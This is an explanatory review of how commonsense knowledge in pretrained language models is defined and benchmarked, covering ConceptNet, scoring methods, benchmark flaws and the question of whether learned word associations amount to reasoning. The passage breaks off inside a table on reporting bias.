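# Commonsense knowledge in pretrained language models: definitions, tests, and whether learned associations count as reasoning

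## What common sense means and how a language model is tested for it

Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge about objects, events and people that most people share and seldom state. For example, most people know that lemons are sour, that a dropped glass may break, and that a friend minds if you forget their birthday. Commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions from such knowledge about everyday situations, including ones the reasoner has not met before. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give machines both since the 1950s, and for a long time they did this by writing down facts and rules. Since about 2018, much of the work has concerned pretrained language models, which are neural networks that learn from a large body of text to predict missing or next words.

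Pretrained language models learn that bears have fur and that people put on shoes to go walking without being deliberately taught, because the words appear together or in similar contexts in what people write. An association is a learned tendency for one word or idea to make another more probable. Researchers disagree about whether such associations are reasoning, knowledge without reasoning, or accidents of the test data, partly because they define common sense differently.

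### A stock of facts or an ability to infer

The oldest definition of common sense in AI is about inference. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1958) counted a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows. The paper proposed a program called the advice taker, which would hold sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do.

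McCarthy's worked example is a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to be at the airport. The program has sixteen premises, including some general rules about actions and the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that the home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around a home and drive around a county. It derives that walking to the car puts the person at the car, that driving then puts the person at the airport, and that the thing to do now is to walk to the car. McCarthy required every premise, apart from the goal and the person's present location, to be something that a machine able to find its way around would already have in memory. A programmer who added facts specifically for the airport problem would solve it without giving the program any common sense. A similar concern applies whenever a language model may have seen the test during training.

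Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, defined commonsense knowledge as "the millions of basic facts and understandings possessed by most people". It covers space, physical objects, social life, time and psychology. Much of it is usually but not always true. Falling off a bicycle tends to hurt, and losing a job tends to upset people, though someone who hated the job may be delighted. Liu and Singh also noted that people leave this knowledge out of what they write because they assume readers already have it. This causes reporting bias, a mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it is true. For example, people write about murders more often than about breathing, which is a problem for any system that learns about the world only from text.

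In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus treated common sense as both knowledge of the world and the ability to reason with it. They worked from questions that require both, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt or whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, and gave no one-line definition. In *AI's hardest problem?*, written for a wider audience, they described common sense simply as knowledge that is commonly held, which leaves out the reasoning.

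A tutorial at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference on language processing, deliberately treated knowledge and reasoning together. It was announced in *Introductory Tutorial* (Sap, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020). Shwartz (2021), one of the instructors, later wrote it up in *Commonsense Reasoning for Natural Language Processing*, with a working definition of common sense as "the basic level of practical knowledge and reasoning" about everyday situations that most people share. Her example is that you may leave a closet door open but not the fridge door, because the food might spoil. Choi (2022), another instructor, puts more emphasis on ability, describing common sense as intuitive reasoning about everyday situations, which requires rich background knowledge.

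All of these definitions are about ordinary life and assume that nearly everybody has common sense. Recent test-builders have kept both ideas. *mSCoRe* (2025), a multilingual set of test questions, rates a question highest if most people could answer it from everyday experience, and lower if it needs expertise or formal reasoning. *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (2025) describes commonsense reasoning as making inferences without needing everything spelled out. None of the definitions specifies how many people "most people" is, or whose everyday life counts.

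A stock of facts and an ability require different tests. A tester can check a stock by asking for the facts one at a time, but checking an ability requires situations whose answers nobody has written down, and these are much harder to find.

### ConceptNet

The best-known attempt to write the stock down is ConceptNet, the database that Liu and Singh's paper introduced. It grew out of a website, Open Mind Common Sense, which opened in 2000. More than 14,000 volunteers filled in blanks such as "A knife is used for ..." and left over 700,000 English sentences. About fifty extraction rules then turned the sentences into assertions, each of which links two short phrases by a named relation. One entry in the current ConceptNet reads:

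> shoes — UsedFor → protect feet (weight 7.48; fifteen contributors)

The weight roughly measures how much support the assertion has. ConceptNet's *shoe* page also lists walking as a use for a shoe, a closet as a place to find one, and footwear as its category. Some entries are noise, such as a Nike ad as a place to find shoes and "buy at Target" as something a shoe can do. Others use different senses of the word. "Holding cards" describes the box that a casino dealer deals from, and "helping a horse walk on pavement" describes a horseshoe.

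The 2004 release of ConceptNet had 1.6 million assertions. About 1.25 million of them, more than three quarters, used relations so general that they recorded little more than an association between two ideas, such as "wedding dress" and "veil". Liu and Singh included these deliberately, to help programs guess the context of a text. Later versions are far larger. Xie and Pu (2021), in *How Commonsense Knowledge Helps with Natural Language Tasks*, put ConceptNet at over 8 million phrases and 21 million links. Researchers use it to supply language models with extra facts and as a source of test questions.

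### Knowledge and reasoning

Suppose a steel ball rolls off a shelf onto a glass table, and one of them breaks. The facts that steel is hard and glass is brittle are knowledge, and using them to work out that the table broke is reasoning. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) divides commonsense ability in the same way, into basic knowledge about the world (water flows down) and the ability to reason over it (water flows down because of gravity). *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025), a set of tests, also classes "common everyday knowledge" as knowledge, and uses "reasoning" only for deriving new conclusions from evidence and prior knowledge.

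The distinction between recall and reasoning is clear in theory, but it is hard to tell from an answer which one produced it. Someone who has read a dozen stories about balls and broken glass can answer "the table" from memory, and that is the same answer they would give if they had worked it out.

Davis and Marcus have a case meant to rule out memory. Stick a pin into a carrot, and you get a hole in the carrot and none in the pin. They presume that no reasoner has a stored fact about pins and carrots, so the conclusion must come from something more general about sharp objects and the things people stick them into. But how general? A rule broad enough for nails in wood and staples in paper may also take in a finger pushed through a knitted mitten, or a pin dipped in water, where the hole fills at once. Nobody, they wrote, had a general answer. Nor does it help to drop rules and suppose that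 the reasoner compares new cases with remembered ones, because one then has to say which features make a carrot relevantly like a plank. (As a test item for today's models the carrot is spoiled, since the paper is on the web and a model may well have read it.)

This matters because everyday life is full of rare cases. Davis and Marcus imagine a robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach at the bottom of a wine glass. It should not pour the wine, but hardly anyone has written that down. A system that only recalls text will do well in common situations and fail in the many uncommon ones, and a test made up of common situations will not reveal the failure.

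Counting the logical operations a test item requires can help distinguish knowledge from reasoning. Zhou and colleagues drew 100 items from each of their test sets and had two annotators count the operations each item needed. Models from 2018 and 2019 were generally less accurate on items that needed more operations, as one would expect if they were better at knowing facts than at reasoning with them. This evidence is indirect, because items that need more operations also tend to be longer and stranger.

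Not everyone separates association from reasoning so sharply. Liu and Singh adopt the computer scientist David Gelernter's idea that human thought runs along a spectrum of mental focus, with logic at the high end and pure association at the low end. On that view, "walk, therefore shoes" can count as a modest kind of reasoning.

### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model does most of its learning from text. The model predicts a word from the words around it, and a training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct word a little more probable. This process repeats across the whole body of text.

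In next-word prediction, the method behind OpenAI's GPT models, the network sees only the words to the left. For a text of words *x*₁ to *x*<sub>T</sub>, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term is the log of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. In masked-word prediction, the method used to train Google's BERT, the training program blanks out words anywhere in a passage and the network predicts them from the text on both sides. The first GPT trained on about 800 million words and word-pieces from books, and BERT on about 3.3 billion from books and Wikipedia. Both models are now outdated, but much of the early work on common sense used them or closely related models.

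In both kinds of training, a model learns facts only to the extent that they help it guess words. Shwartz shows that this learning could be partial in BERT. Given a sentence about a dove's colour with the colour blanked out, the model proposed the wrong colours, so it had learned that the gap needed a colour but not which colour doves are.

After pretraining, a researcher may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning long gave the best scores on commonsense tests, but it makes those scores harder to interpret. The training sets often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of questions, and a model can learn the quirks of the questions along with, or instead of, anything about the world. In zero-shot testing, the model takes the test without training on examples of the task, so a good score is more plausibly due to pretraining.

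### How a model "answers"

A model that has only been pretrained assigns probabilities to words, and the tester turns those into an answer. The numbers below are invented to show the method, using the sentence "Ana decided to go for a walk, so she put on her ___".

| Completion | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| shoes | 0.30 |
| coat | 0.15 |
| slippers | 0.02 |
| kettle | 0.000001 |

The rest of the probability is spread over all the other words the model could produce. If the test offers a choice between "shoes" and "slippers", the tester compares 0.30 with 0.02 and records "shoes" as the model's answer. The tester would record the same answer if "shoes" had scored 0.021. This kind of multiple-choice result shows only which option the model ranked higher, not by how much or whether the model would have produced either word without being offered the choice.

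Longer options need a scoring rule. Zhou and colleagues score a whole sentence *S* of *n* words by the average log probability of its words:

$$\mathrm{Score}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(w_k \mid \mathrm{context}_k)$$

For a next-word model, the context is everything before the word; for a masked model, it is the rest of the sentence, with one word hidden at a time. The formula divides by *n* because each extra word multiplies in another probability below one, which puts long sentences at a disadvantage to short ones whatever their content. Suppose the model gives "walking" a probability of 0.02 after "put on her", and "boots" 0.60 after "walking". Then "walking boots" has a probability of 0.012 and scores lower than "slippers" at 0.02. Averaging the log probabilities over the words of each completion gives "walking boots" −2.21 and "slippers" −3.91, so "walking boots" now scores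 higher, although the model has not changed.

The probability a model gives a word also depends on things other than common sense, such as grammar. Zhou and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "He put an ___ into the fridge", and expect "turkey" to score higher than "elephant" because elephants do not fit into fridges. But only "elephant" is grammatical after "an". Good test items keep such factors equal between the options. Shwartz gives a cleaner example, in which language models score "a musician plays a musical instrument" higher than the same sentence with "dancer". Even there, the model may have seen the similar words "musician" and "musical" close together very often, rather than learned a fact about musicians.

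Today's chat models are further trained to follow instructions, so testers usually ask the question in plain words and grade the written reply. This removes the arithmetic, but testers still have to infer how the model produced its answer. Researchers have built well over a hundred commonsense benchmarks, and *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports systemic flaws in them.

An experiment that Shwartz describes shows that a language model can choose the right answer without a good reason for it. She and her colleagues had models write their own background information before choosing an answer, a method they called self-talk. On most benchmarks, this raised the score over the same kind of model without it. They then showed people some of the notes that had led a model to the correct choice, and the readers judged only 40% of them helpful.

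Suppose a model with no training on the task reads that Ana is going for a walk and ranks "shoes" first. It may have inferred that people who walk outdoors need something on their feet. It may instead have stored only the fact that ConceptNet lists under *shoe*, or learned only that one word tends to follow another. The 0.30 in the table is consistent with any of these explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

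## What the benchmarks cover and what surveys find wrong with them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which researchers use to compare models. Ernest Davis surveyed more than 100 text-based commonsense benchmarks in *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2023). Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that the survey found poor-quality questions across the field, and they add checks of their own. Benchmarks differ in subject matter and in how the model has to answer, and both affect what a score can show about recall or reasoning.

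### Physical, social, temporal and causal questions

Xie and Pu sort the knowledge behind these tests into naive physics, which covers how objects behave, and intuitive psychology, which covers what people want, feel and do. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) adds knowledge about time. All three involve cause and effect, which COPA, a benchmark from 2011, tests directly.

The table gives one real, shortened item of each kind, with acceptable answers in bold. The first three appear in a survey by Bhargava and Ng (2022), *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, and the last in *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020).

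| Subject | Test | Situation | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | PIQA | You have boiled some butter and it is ready. What can you do with it? | pour it onto a plate; **pour it into a jar** |
| Social | SocialIQA | Tracy accidentally presses against Austin in a small elevator. Why? | to get very close to Austin; **to squeeze into the elevator**; to flirt |
| Temporal | TimeDial | A waiter checks a young-looking customer's ID before serving wine. What age must the customer be over? | 4; **18**; **21**; 30 |
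| Causal | COPA | Someone's body casts a shadow over the grass. What was the cause? | **the sun was rising**; the grass was cut |

Papers apply these categories inconsistently. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) classifies HellaSwag, a popular test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, as physical common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, say it tests the plausibility of events and narratives, and Bhargava and Ng file it under abductive reasoning, or finding the likeliest explanation for incomplete observations. The inconsistency may arise partly because test-builders seldom start from a theory of what common sense contains, a criticism that *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) makes of many question-answering benchmarks. A high score on a "physical" test is therefore weak evidence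 about physical knowledge in general.

### Blanks, options and free text

In the simplest format, the model fills in a blank. A tester takes a fact from a database such as ConceptNet, turns it into a sentence with a template, and hides one word. Given "Birds have ___ legs", BERT answered "four". This format comes close to testing recall of individual facts, since the model has nothing to work out.

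Most commonsense benchmarks use multiple choice, because a program can score the answers instantly and every model gets the same options. The drawback is that a model may be able to reject a wrong option because it is odd or badly written, without using the question.

Tests that ask for free text avoid this problem. CommonGen, for example, gives the model a few words and asks for a sentence about an everyday event that uses all of them. Given *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, GPT-2 wrote about a dog throwing a frisbee at a football player. It left out "catch" and got the roles wrong, an error that a multiple-choice test would reveal only if it offered that error as an option. But free text is much harder to mark, because many sentences are acceptable.

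### The first broad comparison of pretrained models

Zhou and colleagues ran one of the first systematic comparisons, using the sentence-scoring method described earlier. They rewrote seven benchmarks so that every item became a choice between complete sentences or passages, then counted how often each model gave the sensible one the highest score. They tested five models without fine-tuning them. These were GPT, GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, the last three of which use the words on both sides of a gap. The table shows the percentage correct for three of the models.

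| Test | What the model must pick | Chance | GPT-2 medium | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction Acceptability | the right linking word, such as "but" or "before" | 50.0 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | what a pronoun refers to | 50.0 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 92.0 |
| Sense Making | the statement that makes sense | 50.0 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 99.1 |
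| Sense Making with Reasoning | why a statement is absurd | 33.3 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 51.2 | 97.5 |
| SWAG | what happens next | 25.0 | 59.7 | 68.3 | 76.1 | 88.0 |
| HellaSwag | what happens next | 25.0 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 94.5 |
| Argument Reasoning, original | the unstated premise of an argument | 50.0 | 46.2 | 47.7 | 54.3 | 90.9 |
| Argument Reasoning, with word cues reduced | the same | 50.0 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 90.9 |

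The models had clearly learned something about everyday life from predicting words, but they scored well below people on most of the tests. SWAG and its revised version, HellaSwag, both ask what happens next. Zhou and colleagues used only the HellaSwag items that came from video descriptions, to keep the two tests comparable. People scored higher on HellaSwag than on SWAG, while RoBERTa-large scored 26 points lower. The way a test-builder writes and selects the answer options can evidently matter as much as the subject.

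Zhou and colleagues concluded that context on both sides of a word helps. RoBERTa-large beat GPT-2 medium on every test, but it had also trained on four times as much text. BERT-large is a fairer comparison because it had about as many parameters as GPT-2 medium and less training text, and it still did better in six of the table's eight rows. In one item that GPT-2 got wrong and RoBERTa got right, Sam pulls up a chair to the piano, finds that something is broken, and has to stand. GPT-2 scores the broken object using only the words before it, so the part about standing can't change the score for "chair" or "piano". The later words affect the total only through their own probabilities.

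More training text also seemed to help. RoBERTa-large has the same design as BERT-large but averaged 67.0% to BERT-large's 59.5%, though its developers had changed the training procedure as well as adding text. The smallest GPT-2 averaged slightly less than the original GPT despite being trained on far more text, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the model being too small to make use of it.

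They also built minimal pairs by adding, deleting, replacing or swapping words in existing items, with 75 pairs for each kind of edit. In one pair, the model first chooses between "People usually like wealth" and "People hardly like wealth". The second item changes "like" to "hate" in both sentences, which reverses the right answer. They called a model consistent on a pair if it got both items right or both wrong, so random guessing would be consistent half the time. RoBERTa-large was consistent on 29% of the pairs made by adding words, 33% of those made by deleting them, 44% by replacing them and 55% by swapping them. The other models mostly did worse.

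Guessing would not produce scores so far below 50%. But a model that always assigned "usually" a higher probability than "hardly" would get one item in each pair wrong and score zero. The low scores suggest that the models often chose a familiar phrase even when the rest of the sentence had reversed its meaning. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' common sense was superficial. With 75 pairs per edit, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so guessing could explain the results for replaced and swapped words but not those for added and deleted words.

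### Strengths and weaknesses by task

Bhargava and Ng reviewed dozens of such studies, mostly of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. These models were fairly good at recalling relations with a single answer and at sorting things into categories (a mango is a fruit). They could also compare objects by size or weight (a chair is smaller than a room). They were poor at numbers and at facts about people or things that had not appeared in their training text.

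On physical questions, the models did better with objects that have a few obvious uses, such as a spoon, than with versatile ones, such as water. They had trouble with basic relations such as before and after or top and bottom, and with familiar objects in unfamiliar roles, such as a glue stick used as a paperweight. They correctly identified that people drive boats and that boats need fuel, but had difficulty connecting what can be done with an object to what the object is like. On social questions, BERT did better when asked why someone did something, or what would happen to them, than when asked what they were like. On TimeDial, even fine-tuned models relied largely on shallow cues about time and failed to follow the conversation.

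Association can lead models to a wrong answer. One question in CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, is what would happen if a woman does not find a daycare. The correct option is that she would try to find a babysitter. Models sometimes chose the option that leaving a baby alone at home is unsafe, which is true and on topic but does not answer the question. Models also tended to avoid "none of the above" when it was correct, perhaps because those words have no particular connection with any question.

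These findings cover models from 2021 or earlier. The best scores were close to human ones, at 93.9% against 95.6% on HellaSwag and 90.1% against 94.9% on PIQA. But Bhargava and Ng thought it unclear what a gain on any one benchmark meant, since predictable question structures and overlapping words let models find answers without reasoning.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on some of the best-known tests are now close to the maximum. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model that picks from given options and never writes text. Jev scored 95.5% on HellaSwag, 91.4% on WinoGrande (a large set of pronoun questions modelled on Winograd schemas), 88.2% on CommonsenseQA (questions about general everyday knowledge) and 97.7% on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. It answered without worked examples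 or written reasoning. It may have seen some of the questions in training, but this can't be checked because its developer has not published the training data.

HellaSwag and ARC therefore no longer separate strong models. On HellaSwag, Jev is within 0.1 points of the human score that Bhargava and Ng list, so the benchmark could not show that another model was better. WinoGrande still separates some models. Deußer and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on the same questions, and it scored 15.1 points lower than Jev. They had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so it might score higher with reasoning on. On HellaSwag, Qwen was at most 6.4 points behind, which puts it at 89% or above. Qwen, like GPT-2, is a next-word model, so any disadvantage GPT-2 had from reading in one direction has not prevented later models of this kind from scoring high.

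The older tests remain useful for small models that have only been pretrained. In *Think Twice* (2026), a group of such models scored between 76% and 82% on PIQA and between 61% and 71% on WinoGrande. The usual PIQA test set has 1,838 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of nearly two points either way and makes many of the rankings within the group unreliable.

Researchers have meanwhile turned to other subjects. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* covers two papers from 2025 about common sense and nineteen about mathematics. These counts include only the papers selected for the survey, not everything published.

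### Recurring flaws

The most damaging flaw is that a model can often choose the right answer without reading the question. Chizhov and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the PIQA answer options without the questions. It chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 86% with the questions and 50% for guessing. HellaSwag has the same problem. On WinoGrande, the model fell to 50% without the sentence, as it should, since the options are single words. But it scored only 59% with the sentence, so the drop was small.

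A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question may still be using some knowledge of the world. Rejecting an option that describes a ridiculous action, for example, takes a kind of common sense. But the score then measures how well the model spots ridiculous options, and is only weak evidence of whether it can work out what suits a particular situation.

Badly written items are even more common, though the problem is less serious than the totals suggest. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to inspect test items, found at least one flaw in 97% of CommonsenseQA items, 70% of ARC items and every HellaSwag item. Most of these flaws break rules that teachers follow when writing exams. The toolkit found shortcuts to the answer in only 4% of CommonsenseQA items and 14% of HellaSwag items. It also flagged 38% of ARC items as contaminated, meaning that they may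 have appeared in models' training data, so ARC's very high scores deserve some suspicion.

In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) audited SocialIQA and two other social tests and found duplicated items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers. They also objected to scoring methods that reward the form of a reply over the reasoning in it.

Even when a test item is sound, a model can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. In *ReTraceQA* (2026), experts read the steps that small language models wrote before answering commonsense questions and found that in 14% to 24% of cases the final answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. This is good evidence that scoring only the answers overstates small models' abilities, but weaker evidence about how they reached those answers, because a model's written steps may not match the computation that produced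 its choice.

The human scores that models are compared with also vary. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists inconsistent human baselines among common problems with reasoning benchmarks, along with leaked test items and reliance on multiple choice. For HellaSwag, Zhou and colleagues report a human score of 94.5% and Bhargava and Ng report 95.6%, partly because the first figure covers only some of the items. This 1.1-point difference is more than ten times the gap between Jev and people.

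### Better items and missing subjects

Chizhov and colleagues set out what a sound benchmark needs. Every answer option should be grammatical and make sense by itself, and the wrong options should be wrong only in relation to the question. The right answer should be clearly better than the others, but not identifiable by its length. Questions should also avoid specialist knowledge, at least in tests for smaller models.

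Repairing an old test to this standard can remove most of its items. GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, keeps about 1,500 of the original 10,000. Chizhov and colleagues warn that strict filtering of HellaSwag would remove most of the items based on video descriptions and leave mainly how-to instructions, which cover a narrower part of everyday life. A cleaner test may also be no better at predicting what a model can do elsewhere.

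Bhargava and Ng found other gaps in coverage, with little work on languages other than English or on people's mental and emotional states. They also noted that text leaves out much of what people learn by seeing and handling things. The language gap has since narrowed, and Global PIQA now covers more than 100 languages.

The answer keys also fit some people's experience better than others'. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) asked disabled and non-disabled people to annotate 300 items from CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA and PIQA, focusing on autism, vision impairments and long COVID. They were concerned that what counts as common sense in these tests may not hold for disabled people. For example, a question about the easiest way to find something in a kitchen may have one obvious answer for a sighted person and a different one for a blind person.

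## Walking and shoes: is an association reasoning, knowledge or an artefact?

When a language model ranks "shoes" first for Ana's walk, some researchers would count the association behind that answer as commonsense reasoning (the reasoning view). Others would call it knowledge and say that reasoning requires something more (the knowledge view). The answer may also come from an artefact, a regularity in the test's items that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure (the artefact view).

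### The reasoning view

If you ask people what Ana needs for her walk, most will say "shoes" without deliberating. If we call that common sense in a person, it seems arbitrary not to call it common sense in a model that gives the same answer because of a similar association. The association is accurate, since people usually put on shoes to go walking. Requiring explicit reasoning steps would hold models to a standard that people seldom meet.

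The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* traces the idea that thinking consists of associations to John Locke and David Hume. Hume held that two ideas become linked when the experiences behind them resemble each other, occur close together, or are cause and effect. In its purest form, which perhaps nobody has ever held, the theory includes only one mental process, the association of ideas.

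Schon, Furbach and Ragni (2022), in *Modeling Associative Reasoning Processes*, treat association as a necessary part of common sense. In one of their examples, a COPA question, a pond freezes over and the task is to choose whether people then skated on it or brought boats to it. Answering requires facts about ice, skating and boats, but a large knowledge base also contains millions of irrelevant ones. Their system uses similarity between words to select the relevant facts, and a theorem prover then draws conclusions from them. This supports a moderate version of the reasoning view, in which reasoning combines association with logic.

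People's associations also contain a good deal of commonsense knowledge. *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (Liu, Cohn and Frermann, 2021) uses a collection in which more than 90,000 people gave as many as three words that came to mind for a cue such as "camping". Only 15% of the links were also in ConceptNet. The collection links "water" directly to "garden", for example, while ConceptNet connects them only through a third idea. Supplying language models with either resource raised their scores on three commonsense benchmarks by similar amounts, though this doesn't settle whether producing associations counts as reasoning.

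*KnowledgeVIS* (2024), which introduces a tool for comparing the words that models put in blanks, makes a bolder claim. It credits BERT with "a strong understanding of complex reasoning" based on examples such as its answers to prompts about what someone needs in order to drive or fly. BERT's top answers included "car" and "map" for driving and "pilot" and "wings" for flying. But the same kind of prompt also led BERT to propose a "woman", "mother" or "wife" as the thing needed for all sorts of goals. One expert who tried the tool found that BERT and two related models predicted that both cows and wolves eat meat, and concluded that the models relied only on the words. If answers like "wings" count as evidence of reasoning, the error about cows seems to count as evidence against it.

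### The knowledge view

On the knowledge view, reasoning means applying a general rule to new cases, and an association between two ideas is not a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with *green* and *toucan*. Someone who associates the two tends to think of one after thinking of the other, whereas the thought that a toucan is green is a claim that can be true or false and from which other claims follow. Similarly, an association between *walking* and *shoes* doesn't specify whether walking requires shoes, wears them out or is what they are for.

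In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) tried to test whether models can connect what people do with objects to what those objects are like. They collected judgements about objects, their properties and what people do with them. For example, people wear, lace up and kick off boots. They then fine-tuned BERT and other models to decide whether two items go together. Some pairs combined an object with an action, a connection people often write down. Others combined an action with a property, such as plugging something in and its using electricity, a connection people rarely spell out.

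The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the true pairs it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Pairs | Averaged over | Coin flip | BERT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and action | objects | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Action and property | actions | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Action and property | properties | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

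Forbes and colleagues concluded that such models "only learn associations that are explicitly written down". The striking contrast depends partly on the scoring. When they pooled all the action–property decisions instead of averaging by action or property, BERT scored 0.37 and the expert 0.40. The human figures also come from one expert's answers to 50 items per task. The object–action task was easy, since always giving the most common answer for each action scored 0.82 when averaged over objects.

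Later models did better on questions of this kind. Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, wrote 320 yes-or-no questions about the physical world, such as whether a rope must be bendy or whether a wool fibre can contain a credit card. They meant the questions to be surprising and discarded any they found already answered on the web. They also looked separately at one-way relations, such as a core being part of an apple, because a bare association between *apple* and *core* works in both directions. One of the largest GPT-3 models scored within the range of 61 human participants on half of the sixteen relations tested. ChatGPT did far better than that model on the qualities of objects, but was still at the lower end of the human range for several part–whole relations. Forbes and colleagues' conclusion about BERT therefore doesn't extend straightforwardly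 to later models.

Training a model on which words follow which does not show that it has learned only associations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that learning by association can produce something other than an association. A child whose father makes dinner whenever he comes home may come to link the two ideas, or may learn the rule that if he is home, dinner will come soon. The child can draw conclusions from the rule. To find out whether a model has learned a link or a rule, researchers have to test it on new cases, and the robins-and-birds experiment does this while controlling what the model sees in training.

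### The artefact view

The artefact view is a claim about the test score more than about the model. If the options in a test item are that Ana puts on her shoes or puts on her kettle, a model can rule out the kettle without reading about the walk, just as Gemma 3 12B could answer most PIQA items without seeing the questions. A correct answer to such an item doesn't show whether the model connects walking with shoes, let alone whether it reasons about them.

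Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) take this position on Winograd schemas in *Back to Square One*, arguing that rising scores may not reflect progress in commonsense reasoning. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) raise the same concern about commonsense benchmarks more widely in *Shortcutted Commonsense*. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested it in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* by scoring the answer options without the questions. This control matters most for HellaSwag.

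A model that passes a test by exploiting an artefact may still have common sense, since it may know about walking without needing that knowledge to answer. The artefact view is therefore compatible with both the reasoning view and the knowledge view, but it has to be ruled out before a test score can count in favour of either.

### Measuring an association with pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor measure of how strongly two words are associated, because common words turn up with everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

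$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of passages that contain the word *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. If the words were independent, *P*(*x*, *y*) would equal *P*(*x*) times *P*(*y*), and the PMI would be zero. With base-2 logarithms, each extra point of PMI means the pair is twice as common relative to chance.

Take an invented collection of a million passages, of which 2,000 contain "walking", 1,000 contain "shoes" and 100 contain both. Then:

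$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{0.0001}{0.002 \times 0.001} = \log_2 50 \approx 5.64$$

The two words would appear together in 2 passages by chance alone, so they occur together 50 times as often as expected. The next table adds three words, also with invented counts.

| Word paired with "walking" | Passages with the word | Passages with both | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shoes | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 5.64 |
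| the | 600,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| legs | 4,000 | 40 | 8 | 2.32 |
| gaiters | 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 6.64 |

"The" occurs with "walking" far more often than "shoes" does, but no more often than chance would predict. "Gaiters" has the highest PMI, but that score is based on two passages, and PMI is known to be unreliable for rare words. "Legs" scores well below "shoes", although people ordinarily need their legs to walk and can walk barefoot.

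PMI is the same in both directions, but how well one word predicts the other depends on the direction. In these counts, 5% of the passages with "walking" contain "shoes", while 10% of the passages with "shoes" contain "walking". Human associations can be lopsided too. *Toucan* may bring *green* to mind more readily than the reverse, because green is linked to many other things.

Besides learning which words appear together, language models learn that words used in similar contexts are alike. A model that has often read about walking in shoes may therefore connect walking with "moccasins" even if the two words seldom appear together. This makes PMI only a rough guide to what a model has learned, and it is more useful for checking whether a test item could have been answered from simple word counts.

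PMI can also help score answers. It can be rewritten as the log of *P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*y*), where *x* is now the question and *y* an answer option. Li and colleagues tried this to discount options that a model rates as likely whatever the question is. Suppose "coat" has a probability of 0.15 with or without Ana's walk, while "shoes" rises from 0.10 to 0.30 when the walk is mentioned. The ratio is 1 for "coat" and 3 for "shoes", so only "shoes" gets a positive score for fitting the situation. On most of their benchmarks, accuracy was higher with the average log probability, which makes no such correction. They recommended that anyone who uses the average log probability also report how well the model does when given only the answers.

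### Links in the world, in text and in one dataset

Two words may occur together because the things they describe go together in the world. For example, people wear shoes to walk, and glasses break when dropped. A model that learns such a link from text has learned something true, even if only as a pattern of words.

Other links are stronger in text than in life, because of reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this in counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time". They also compared crashes in the United States in 2006 with how often the web text mentioned each kind:

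| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of a crash or accident |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 269,158 |
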